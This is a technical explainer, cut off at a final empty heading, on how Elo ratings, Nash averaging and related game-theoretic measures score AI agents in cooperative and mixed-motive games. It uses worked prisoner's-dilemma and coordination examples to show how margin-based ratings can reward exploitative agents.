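# Elo, Nash averaging and α-Rank as measures of cooperative and mixed-motive AI agents

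## The score table that all three measures start from

Elo, Nash averaging and α-Rank score AI agents using the results of games between them. Elo, which comes from chess, estimates playing strength from wins and losses. Nash averaging rates agents against the strongest mix of opponents, and α-Rank ranks them by how well they do in a simulated evolution. An agent here is any program that makes a player's choices, such as a Go engine or a large language model (LLM) told to haggle over a price. Researchers built these measures mainly for games in which one side wins what the other loses.

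*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which LLM agents had to find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners, in scenarios such as haggling and collective action by workers. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo, then had the top five play one another to decide the winner. The partners were also AI agents, although Smith and colleagues expect such systems to deal with people as well. Scoring AI agents only on how they play with one another leaves open whether a high scorer would be a good partner for a person. This matters more once developers select and train agents on the score, because a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it their target (Goodhart's law).

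All three measures can start from the same table of average results for every pairing of agents. Reading this table takes a little game theory.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how well the player does. A strategy is a plan for what the player does in every situation that can arise. Players may also choose among strategies at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy), and their payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes.

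Games differ in how far the players' interests coincide. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the payoffs add up to zero, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal, but at different prices.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that pure conflict is rare. They note that there are 144 distinct games with two players and two strategies each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Machine-learning research has nevertheless paid a lot of attention to pure conflict. Using keywords as a rough proxy, they found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and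 reinforcement-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, against 2% in economics papers. They suggest that this may be because efficient methods exist for solving two-player zero-sum games. This focus on conflict probably also explains why the best-known rating methods suit contests better than partnerships.

"Solving" a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players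 would do better if they both cooperated.

### From many matches to one table

Go and negotiation in plain English have too many possible strategies to write down, so researchers treat whole agents as the strategies. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Each variant of the program counts as one strategy, and the payoffs are the variants' win rates against each other over many full games. A player in this larger game, called a meta-game or an empirical game, chooses only which agent to send. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of LLM agents in social dilemmas, suggests thinking of the players as users who each pick an LLM from a list based on how well it has performed.

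*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the approach to simulation studies of auctions and supply chains in the early 2000s. In the simplest version, the analyst picks a pool of agents, runs each pairing many times and records the average payoffs in a score table M. M(i,j) is agent i's average payoff when it plays with agent j, and M(j,i) is j's average payoff in those same matches. One table is enough if the game is symmetric, meaning that the two roles are interchangeable. If they aren't, as with buyers and sellers, the analyst can have every agent play both roles and average the results, but this hides any difference between the roles.

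Any such table has two weaknesses, the first of which is noise. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if no entry is off by more than ε, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table no player of the true game could gain more than 2ε by switching. Small errors therefore do limited damage, but keeping errors small requires enough matches. For an auction game with three simple bidding strategies, Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of every distinct combination. Tewolde and colleagues, who had to pay for LLM calls, repeated each combination three times and based their conclusions on aggregates because single cells may not reach statistical significance.

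The second weakness is coverage, which more matches cannot fix. The table contains only the agents that someone put into the pool, usually a tiny fraction of those possible. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that programs trained far beyond human level by self-play, meaning play against copies of themselves, can only really be evaluated against each other. Tewolde and colleagues make the broader point that games that are not zero-sum have no independent yardstick of performance, so an agent can only be measured relative to some population. It then matters a great deal whether that population includes people or anything that behaves like them.

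### The PD pool: three strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

A small table makes this easier to check by hand. Three agents play the prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each pair plays ten rounds. Always Cooperate and Always Defect do what their names suggest. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

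Two agents that cooperate throughout earn 3 points each per round, or 30 each over ten rounds, and two that defect throughout earn 10 each. Against Always Cooperate, Always Defect earns 5 points per round, or 50 in total, while Always Cooperate earns 0. Against Tit for Tat, Always Defect earns 5 points in the first round, when Tit for Tat cooperates and earns 0. Both defect in the remaining nine rounds and earn 1 point each per round, so Always Defect finishes with 14 points and Tit for Tat with 9.

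| Points earned by ↓ when playing with → | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always Defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Each row lists the points one agent earns. The simplest rating is the row's average, which counts every pairing equally, including each agent's match with its own copy. Always Defect ranks first with an average of 24.7 points, followed by Tit for Tat with 23 and Always Cooperate with 20.

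Each column shows what an agent's partners earn, so the columns are the best place to start when choosing a partner. Someone who plays like Tit for Tat, willing to cooperate but not to be exploited twice, earns 30 points with Always Cooperate, 30 with Tit for Tat and 9 with Always Defect. On average across all three agents, partners of Always Cooperate earn 36.7 points, partners of Tit for Tat 24.7 and partners of Always Defect 6.3, which reverses the row ranking. The 50 points that Always Defect earns by exploiting Always Cooperate raise the first average a lot, but Always Defect ranks last even without that score, because each of the three agents earns least with it as a partner.

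The pool also has more than one equilibrium. If both sides send Always Defect, neither gains by switching alone, since Tit for Tat would earn 9 instead of 10. If both send Tit for Tat, neither gains either, since Always Defect would earn 14 instead of 30. The second equilibrium, though, is partly an artefact of who is in the pool. Imagine a fourth agent that copies Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Against Tit for Tat it would earn 27 + 5 = 32, more than the 30 that Tit for Tat earns with itself, and the cooperative equilibrium would be gone. (This is why Tewolde and colleagues do not tell their agents when the game ends, and continue after each round with probability 0.8.)

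### The convention pool: two agents and an outsider

The second example has no conflict. Two cooks share a narrow kitchen and a single score, and they can pass each other on the left or on the right. Each habit is a convention, meaning an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both cooks follow it. Agent A follows one convention and agent B follows the other. Two copies of A score 10 together and two copies of B score 9, because A's convention is slightly more efficient. A paired with B scores 2.

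The example also includes a human proxy, a model that researchers train on records of human play and use in tests as a stand-in for a person. The proxy tends to follow B's convention, perhaps because most people do, and it scores 3 with A and 7 with B. It is not part of the pool, so its column lies outside the score table.

| Shared score of ↓ with → | A | B | Human proxy (outside the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
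| A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Inside the pool, A averages 6 points and B averages 5.5. A's whole advantage comes from self-play, because in cross-play, where separately made agents meet, A and B necessarily get the same 2 points. Both sides sending A and both sides sending B are equilibria, so equilibrium analysis doesn't settle which agent is better. The proxy earns 7 with B but only 3 with A. No calculation on the four scores inside the pool could have revealed this, because swapping the proxy's two scores would leave those four unchanged.

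### What a pair produces, and who gets more of it

In the PD pool the relevant information is in the table, in the columns. Whether a rating makes use of it depends on which part of the table the rating takes as input, and a bit of algebra separates the parts cleanly. Write Mᵀ for M transposed, the table with rows and columns exchanged, so that its entry for (i,j) is M(j,i), the partner's payoff. Then

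M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2.

For each pair of agents, the first part contains half of the joint score, which is the sum of what both earned. It stays the same when the agents trade places. The second part contains half of the margin, M(i,j) − M(j,i), which is how much more agent i earned than its partner in the same match. It changes sign when the agents trade places. There is only one way to split the table into two such parts, because adding the table to its transpose cancels the second part and leaves twice the first.

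Here is the PD pool again, with each entry written as half the joint score plus or minus half the margin:

| | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 + 0 | 25 − 25 | 30 + 0 |
| Always Defect | 25 + 25 | 10 + 0 | 11.5 + 2.5 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 + 0 | 11.5 − 2.5 | 30 + 0 |

In a zero-sum game the first part is zero, because the players' scores always sum to zero. (With win rates, which add up to 1, it is one half in every cell and equally uninformative.) In a common-payoff game the second part is zero, because partners always earn the same score. Mixed-motive games generally have both parts.

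The split comes from work on bargaining. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, divide any two-person game, symmetric or not, into a team game in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs and a zero-sum game over the difference. They say that others seem to have had the idea earlier, but that they know of no published version. Their companion paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), gives an example with two hot-dog vendors, who can each sell at an airport with 80 customers or on a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1. If they act independently, both go to the beach, share the customers and earn $300 and $100. In the team game, their best joint choice is for the first vendor to take the beach and the second the airport, which earns them $680 in total. The zero-sum game then determines a fair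 division, in which the first vendor pays the second $160, leaving them with $440 and $240.

Kalai and Kalai assume that the players can pay each other and that money measures what they care about. Adding two agents' payoffs in a score table makes sense only under a similar assumption, that points mean the same thing to both agents. This assumption is harmless in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but much less obviously so when one of the players is a person.

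Agent i earns half the joint score plus half its margin, and its partner earns half the joint score minus half that margin. At a given joint score, whatever the agent gains by improving its margin, its partner loses. A rating based only on margins can therefore mislead someone choosing a partner, because it can reward an agent for taking from its partner and gives no credit for what the two produce together. In the PD pool, Always Defect has a margin of +50 against Always Cooperate and +5 against Tit for Tat, and no agent has a positive margin against it. Tit for Tat never finishes ahead of anyone, since it defects only after its partner has. Two Tit for Tat players who make 60 points together have a margin of 0, and so do two defectors who make 20. In the convention pool every margin is 0, so margins cannot distinguish A from B, even before the human proxy is considered.

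Balduzzi and colleagues, who introduced Nash averaging, define an evaluation method as a function that takes an antisymmetric table, one in which M(j,i) is always −M(i,j), and returns a number for each player. That definition fits contests, where only the margin matters. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists both Elo and Nash averaging as defined only for two-player zero-sum games. To apply either one to the PD pool, an analyst must first turn the payoffs into wins or margins, which discards the joint scores.

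## Elo: ratings from wins and losses

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess around 1960. It is still a common default for ranking game-playing programs. For example, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank eleven LLMs at chess.

Every agent i has a rating r(i), and the predicted probability that i beats j is

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

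Elo predictions depend only on the gap between two agents' ratings. Agents with equal ratings each have a predicted probability of winning of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the chess ranking, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, and the highest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came out at 1325, which implies odds of about 2,000 to 1. Each pair of models played only 40 games, far too few to check such odds directly, so the estimate relies on chains of results through the models rated between them.

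After a match, agent i's rating changes by K × (S − p(i,j)), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. Agent j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If i is rated 1600 and j is rated 1400, i's predicted probability of winning, p(i,j), is 0.76. With K = 32, a win raises i's rating by 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points, a draw lowers it by 8.3 and a loss lowers it by 24.3.

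The ratings settle when these gains and losses balance. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every agent's predicted win total equals its actual win total, where the total is the sum of its win rates against all the others. In a round-robin, where every pair plays equally often, an agent's predicted total rises with its rating, so the ratings must put the agents in the same order as their actual totals. Elo therefore ranks agents in a full round-robin by average win rate, regardless of which opponents they beat, and the ratings add only the size of the gaps. When agents face different opponents, Elo also corrects for how strong those opponents were.

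Elo uses the same prediction formula as the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model in which each player has a fixed strength and the odds depend only on the difference between two players' strengths. Elo's update estimates those strengths one match at a time, but an analyst who has all the results can also fit the model directly. TrueSkill, a related system from Microsoft, tracks how uncertain each player's rating is and uses a bell curve in place of Elo's logistic curve.

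An agent that wins every match has no finite rating in this model, because any finite rating predicts a lower total score than the agent actually earned. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which rates game-playing agents against a fixed pool of opponents, avoids this by adding one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating.

### Cycles

Elo gives each agent a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The log-odds of a match, log(p/(1 − p)), are proportional to the rating gap under Elo's formula. Going around any three agents, the gaps cancel:

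(r(i) − r(j)) + (r(j) − r(k)) + (r(k) − r(i)) = 0.

Elo can therefore fit the results exactly only if the log-odds around every triple sum to zero, and Balduzzi and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. In a cycle all three log-odds are positive, so their sum can't be zero. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches whose outcome is certain.

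Balduzzi and colleagues found a less extreme case among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, and the policy version always beat a rival program, Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo and their proposed extension, multidimensional Elo (mElo), to the results of eight programs, including these three. The table compares both sets of predictions with the three programs' actual results.

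| Probability that the first program wins | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. It rates the policy version highest, then the value version, then Zen. Win totals among these three programs (1.3, 1.1 and 0.6) give the same order, because the policy version's perfect record against Zen outweighs its losses to the value version.

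mElo picks the right favourite every time. In its simplest form, it gives each agent two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a(i)b(j) − b(i)a(j) to the rating gap. This term changes sign when the agents trade places, as it must if one agent's gain is the other's loss, but it does not have to cancel around a triple. To see how it represents a cycle, give rock, paper and scissors equal ratings and treat (a, b) as coordinates, with the three spaced evenly around a circle. The extra term is then positive for each of them against the next one around the circle and negative against the previous one. Across all eight Go programs, the size of the prediction errors (the square root of their summed squares) fell from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with mElo. The cost is three numbers per agent instead of one, and those three numbers do not in general yield a ranking.

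Ratings with more numbers also take more data to estimate. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight real datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes on which of two LLM answers is better, and rejected it on all eight. Even so, Elo often predicted the next result better than a version of mElo. In tennis, where the average player had about 50 matches, Elo's prediction loss was 0.624 against mElo's 0.637 (lower is better). In the card game Hearthstone, which had 27 competitors with over 4,600 games each, mElo did slightly better, at 0.685 against 0.690.

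Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the errors a simple model makes because its assumptions are wrong and the errors a complex model makes because it is still learning. A small pool of AI agents that play thousands of matches looks more like the Hearthstone data, so modelling cycles could be worthwhile there, but I would not count on a large gain.

 In the LLM votes, with about 23,000 comparisons per model, Elo and mElo predicted almost equally well.

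### Misrankings without a cycle

Elo can also rank two agents in the wrong order when the results contain no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player examples in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 almost always beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its matches against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95% of its matches against player 3. Each player's win rates against the other two then add up to 1.10 for player 1, 1.40 for player 2 and 0.50 for player 3. Elo therefore ranks player 2 first and predicts that it will usually beat player 1, although player 1 wins most of their matches.

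Bertrand and colleagues address this by giving each player a consistency score as well as a strength. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistency scores, so a consistent player reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. They tested the method by hiding a fifth of the entries in win-rate tables from a range of games. On average, it predicted the hidden entries better than mElo while using fewer numbers per player.

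Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) approach the same problem through voting theory in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. They show that Elo may not give first place to a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. In their example, two votes rank three agents in the order A, B, C, and three votes rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by 3 votes to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B by 5 to 0, which gives A 7 wins in 10 comparisons and C only 6, so Elo ranks A first.

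Soft Condorcet Optimization instead looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons in the votes. The order C, A, B contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons, and A, C, B contradicts 5. A's wins in every comparison with B no longer help it outrank C, because both orders place A above B. The number of contradictions jumps suddenly as the ratings change, which makes it hard to minimise, so the method replaces each jump with a smooth curve and adjusts the ratings step by step.

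Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest allowed rating at the best solution. The step-by-step search may not find that solution, but on real voting data with up to 500 options, it ranked the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every size group. They also used their method to predict the finishing order in online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayal. It put about 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players per game in the wrong order, slightly fewer than Elo's 8.3.

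Whether Elo's order is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. A wins 70% of the time against an opponent drawn at random from the other two, and C wins 60%, so A is the better entrant for a round-robin. However, A leads only because B is in the pool, and adding copies of B would increase its lead.

### What counts as a win when agents cooperate

The matches described so far have had obvious winners, but in a negotiation or a shared kitchen, the analyst has to define one. This may be worth doing when raw scores are hard to compare between scenarios. Randomised settings caused this problem in Smith and colleagues' mixed-motive contest, so they chose Elo.

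A win could mean that an agent earns more than its partner in the match, earns more than a rival candidate earned with the same partners, or is on a team that beats another team. Only the first definition discards the shared part of the payoff.

If a win means earning more than the partner, Always Defect beats both other agents in the PD pool, and those two draw with each other. Always Defect therefore ranks first, and the other two tie with half a point each out of a possible two.

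Always Defect has no finite rating without a correction such as the imaginary draw. Suppose each pair plays ten matches, and set the ratings of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate to 0. With one imaginary draw, Always Defect scores 20.5 out of 21, which gives it a rating of about 645. With 100 matches per pair, its rating is about 1,041. The three strategies play identically in both cases, so the roughly 400 extra points come only from the larger number of matches.

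Always Defect earns 14 points against Tit for Tat, less than half of the 30 that Always Cooperate earns with the same partner. But under this definition, Always Defect's 14–9 result is a win, while Always Cooperate's 30–30 result is only a draw. An agent can therefore raise its rating by making both players worse off, as long as its partner loses more.

Elo also ignores the margin of a win or loss. Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate tie even though Tit for Tat loses to Always Defect by 5 points and Always Cooperate loses by 50, because each result counts as one defeat. The same problem arises in ordinary contests such as poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked ten models at poker by winnings rather than by Elo. Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

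In the convention pool every margin is 0, so every match is a draw and both agents get the same rating. The predicted score of 0.5 is exactly right, and it would still be right if A and B scored 10 together instead of 2.

The improvements to Elo described above don't help here. The PD pool has no cycle for mElo to capture, and Always Defect is a Condorcet winner, so Soft Condorcet Optimization would also put it first. In the convention pool, every game is a draw.

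The analyst can instead compare two candidates on the same task and count the one that earns more as the winner. *RoboPhD* (2026), a method for improving AI agents by repeated competition, gives three agents the same 20 problems and compares each pair by average score. The same rule works when candidates are scored with the same partners instead of on the same problems.

In the PD pool, each of the three agents can serve as the partner in turn. Always Defect earns more than either rival when the partner is Always Cooperate (50 against 30) or another Always Defect (10 against 9 and 0). It earns less than either when the partner is Tit for Tat (14 against 30), but it still wins four of its six comparisons and ranks first. Tit for Tat comes second with three points, and Always Cooperate comes last with two. The row averages give the same order.

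Under this definition, an agent can win by creating more value with a partner. But only the candidate's own earnings count, so an agent can also win by exploiting its partner. If the winner were instead the candidate whose partner earned more, Elo's formulas would stay the same, but Always Defect would lose all six comparisons.

In a common-payoff game, both partners receive the same payoff, so this conflict disappears. In the convention pool, A scores higher than B when the partner is A (10 against 2), and B scores higher when the partner is B (9 against 2), which leaves them level. Partners don't have to be candidates, though. If the human proxy is added as a third partner, B moves ahead, because it scores 7 with the proxy and A scores 3.

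In team games such as capture the flag, teammates share a result. A win therefore rewards any cooperation that helped the team beat its opponents, but it is hard to work out how much each member contributed.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem with Werewolf, a party game in which six villagers try to identify and vote out two secret werewolves, who try to outlast them. Two of the villagers have special powers. When one LLM played all eight roles, the villagers won 57% of games, even after the researchers had changed the rules to make the game fairer. A model's raw win rate therefore depends on both its skill and the roles it happens to be assigned.

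The paper's main ranking uses a method that estimates each model's contribution in each role. A team version of Elo gave a similar order but separated the best models less clearly. The paper lists how to divide credit for a team's result among individual models as an open question for future multiplayer games.

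## Nash averaging: ratings against the strongest mix of opponents

Adding copies of an agent to a pool can change the other agents' Elo ratings, even though the copies bring no new information. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Elo rates all three equally. If the pool gains a second copy of C, A's rating drops by 63 points and B's rises by 63, because A usually loses to C and B usually beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies would not change the other agents' ratings.

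### How the method works

Nash averaging needs an antisymmetric table D, in which D(i,j) is positive if agent i tends to beat agent j, and D(j,i) = −D(i,j). Balduzzi and colleagues use the log-odds of i beating j, but score margins are also antisymmetric.

Two imaginary players then play a zero-sum game on the table. Each chooses a mix of agents, which is a probability for every agent in the pool. If one player chooses the mix p and the other chooses q, the payoff to the player with p is the average result of an agent drawn from p against an agent drawn from q:

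Σ p(i) D(i,j) q(j), summed over all i and j.

The player with q gets minus that amount. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than 0, and at a Nash equilibrium each chooses a mix that no agent in the pool beats on average. Several mixes may be unbeatable in this sense. Nash averaging uses the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one. If p* is that mix, an agent's rating is its average result against it:

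r(i) = Σ D(i,j) p*(j), summed over all j.

No rating can be above 0, and every agent with some weight in the mix gets 0. If one agent beats all the others, the mix contains only that agent, and each of the others is rated by its result against that agent.

In a three-way cycle, each agent's weight is proportional to the size of the result between the other two. For the three Go programs whose results Elo mispredicted, it is easier to measure results as the win rate minus the loss rate, because the policy version always beat Zen and a certain win has infinite log-odds. The results are 0.4 for the value version against the policy version, 1 for the policy version against Zen and 0.2 for Zen against the value version. The mix is then 62.5% value version, 25% Zen and 12.5% policy version, and all three programs have a rating of 0. The policy version, which Elo ranked first, gets the smallest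 weight.

### Why copies make no difference

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a stronger cycle, in which each win has log-odds of 4.6, or a probability of about 99%. With three agents, each has a weight of one third in the mix and a rating of 0. The table shows the effect of their adding a second copy of C.

| Agent | Weight in the mix | Nash average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
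| A | 1/3 | 0 | −1.15 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1.15 |
| C, first copy | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, second copy | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

A's plain average is (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15, because its loss to C counts twice. In the Nash average, the two copies share the weight that C had alone, so A's result is 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, as before.

Every opponent does equally well against each copy of C, so its average result against a mix doesn't depend on how the copies' total weight is divided among them. Splitting C's weight between copies therefore turns an unbeatable mix for the old pool into one for the new pool, and adding the copies' weights together does the reverse. If the old pool has only one unbeatable mix, which is typical unless some results are exact draws, no rating can change.

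Copies can still change ratings, though, when there are several unbeatable mixes. Suppose A and B always draw, and C loses to A by 1 and to B by 2. Any mix of A and B is unbeatable. Nash averaging picks the most even one, half A and half B, which gives C a rating of −1.5. If someone adds a copy of B, the most even mix becomes a third each of A, B and the copy, and C's rating falls to −1.67. Balduzzi and colleagues state their theorem without this exception, but their proof covers only the set of unbeatable mixes, not the use of entropy to choose among them. The effect is limited to the ratings of agents outside the mix.

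### Sudden jumps

A bigger practical problem is that a tiny change in the results can cause a large change in the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by blending a cycle with a simple order of strength. In the cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with log-odds of 1. In the simple order, X beats Y by 1, Y beats Z by 1 and X beats Z by 2. They add ε times the simple order to the cycle, which gives these log-odds:

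- X against Y: 1 + ε
- Y against Z: 1 + ε
- Z against X: 1 − 2ε

When ε is below 1/2, Z still beats X, so the cycle remains. The weights of X, Y and Z are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, and all three ratings are 0. When ε is above 1/2, X beats both Y and Z and has all the weight. The ratings are then 0 for X, −(1 + ε) for Y and 1 − 2ε for Z.

At ε = 0.49, Z beats X 50.5% of the time and all three agents tie. At ε = 0.51, X beats Z 50.5% of the time and Y's rating is −1.51, which corresponds to an 18% chance of beating X. Y falls from joint first to a clear last, although no win rate changes by more than about one percentage point. An analyst would need about 10,000 matches between X and Z just to reduce the standard error of their win rate to half a percentage point.

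The mix does stay nearly unbeatable when the errors in the table are small. If no entry is off by more than δ, no agent can beat the estimated mix by more than δ on average, which is half the bound that Tuyls and colleagues proved for games in general. But agents' results against the estimated mix may be very different from their results against the true one.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, learn a separate mix for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users. They remove the jumps by adding a penalty to the game, which makes the equilibrium unique and limits how far it can move when the table changes. However, a common form of the penalty penalises uneven mixes. This pulls every agent towards the same weight, so an agent and its copies would again gain combined weight. Balduzzi and colleagues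 mention the same trade-off with an older way of smoothing the equilibrium.

### The same idea in voting theory

Voting theorists had found this solution decades earlier. Suppose voters rank several options, and the table records how many more voters prefer one option to the other in each pair. A maximal lottery is a random choice among the options that no other choice, random or not, beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed the general form in 1984. Marris and colleagues write that Nash averaging "rediscovered maximal lotteries" and extended them from vote counts to any zero-sum payoffs.

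Voting theory also provides a reason to choose this method over others. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that, given a few mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two requirements. The first is that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. The second concerns clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Clones should share the probability that one of them would have had alone, divided as the voters would divide it if only the clones were available. No rule without randomness can meet even a weaker pair of requirements. Brandl and Brandt's rule returns every maximal lottery when there are several, so it avoids the problem with choosing by entropy.

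Maximal lotteries have the same jumps. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models, in which English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Calculating the lottery from the example's numbers gives model 3 almost half the weight when English speakers are just under half of the voters, and none when they are just over half.

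Khalaf and colleagues also computed the maximal lottery for votes on LMArena, a site where people compare two LLM answers. It put all the weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall but fell well short for users of some languages. Their alternative, which maximises the lowest win rate among the language groups, spread the weight over four models.

### Margins between cooperating agents

For the PD pool, the table D contains the margins. Always Defect finishes ahead of both other agents, so it gets all the weight and a rating of 0. The other agents' ratings are their margins against Always Defect, which are −5 for Tit for Tat and −50 for Always Cooperate.

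Nash averaging improves on Elo in one respect, because it gives Tit for Tat credit for losing to Always Defect by much less than Always Cooperate does. But each agent's rating depends only on its match with Always Defect, so what the two cooperators earn together still doesn't affect their ratings.

Clone invariance makes matters worse here. In a pool with a hundred copies of Tit for Tat, Always Defect would earn 14 points in almost every match, while each copy would earn 30 against another copy. Always Defect would still rank first because it would beat each copy by 5.

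In the convention pool, all margins are 0, so every mix is unbeatable. Nash averaging picks the most even mix, half A and half B, and gives both agents a rating of 0. Applying the method to the payoffs instead of the margins would keep the joint scores, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that choosing the equilibrium by entropy does not protect against copies in games that are not zero-sum.

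### Partners as tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a version for agents that perform tasks, such as playing video games. The table contains each agent's score on each task. One imaginary player picks a mix of agents to maximize the average score, and a second picks a mix of tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score on the second player's mix of tasks.

The tasks can also be partners. If the entries are shared scores, the ratings depend on what each pair achieved together, which margins leave out. In a mixed-motive game, the analyst has to decide whose points to enter. In the prisoner's dilemma pool, Always Defect is the hardest partner whether the entries are each candidate's own points or the pair's joint score. With own points, the ratings are 10 for Always Defect, 9 for Tit for Tat and 0 for Always Cooperate. With joint scores, they are 50 for Always Cooperate,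 23 for Tit for Tat and 20 for Always Defect, although all 50 points in Always Cooperate's match go to its partner.

The choice of the hardest partners matters a lot in this example. Two candidates, A and B (not the agents in the convention pool), each play a common-payoff game with a skilled partner and with a saboteur who tries to keep the score low.

| Shared score of ↓ with → | Skilled partner | Saboteur |
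|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 2 |

Both candidates score less with the saboteur, so the player who picks partners puts all the weight on the saboteur. B gets a rating of 2 and A gets 1, so B ranks first. Without the saboteur, A ranks first with 10 against B's 7. The ranking doesn't depend on how common saboteurs are. If a share s of partners are saboteurs, A averages 10 − 9s and B averages 7 − 5s, so B is the better choice only if more than three quarters of partners are saboteurs. Adding more skilled partners to the table wouldn't help A, because they would still get no weight.

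Rescaling the scores changes the answer again. Balduzzi and colleagues rescale the scores on each Atari video game to run from 0 to 1, because points aren't comparable between games. Doing the same here would give A a score of 1 with the skilled partner and 0 with the saboteur, and B the opposite. Each partner would get half the weight, and the candidates would tie at 0.5, because B's one-point advantage with the saboteur would count as much as A's three-point advantage with the skilled partner.

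The convention pool also ends in a tie, even if the partners include the human proxy. With A, B and the proxy as partners, Nash averaging puts one third of the weight on A and two thirds on the proxy, and both agents get a rating of 5.33. B does better than A with the proxy, but its poor results with A as a partner cancel out that advantage. An analyst who only cares about how well agents work with people would have to remove A and B from the list of partners, and B would then rank first.

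### When the worst partner is the right standard

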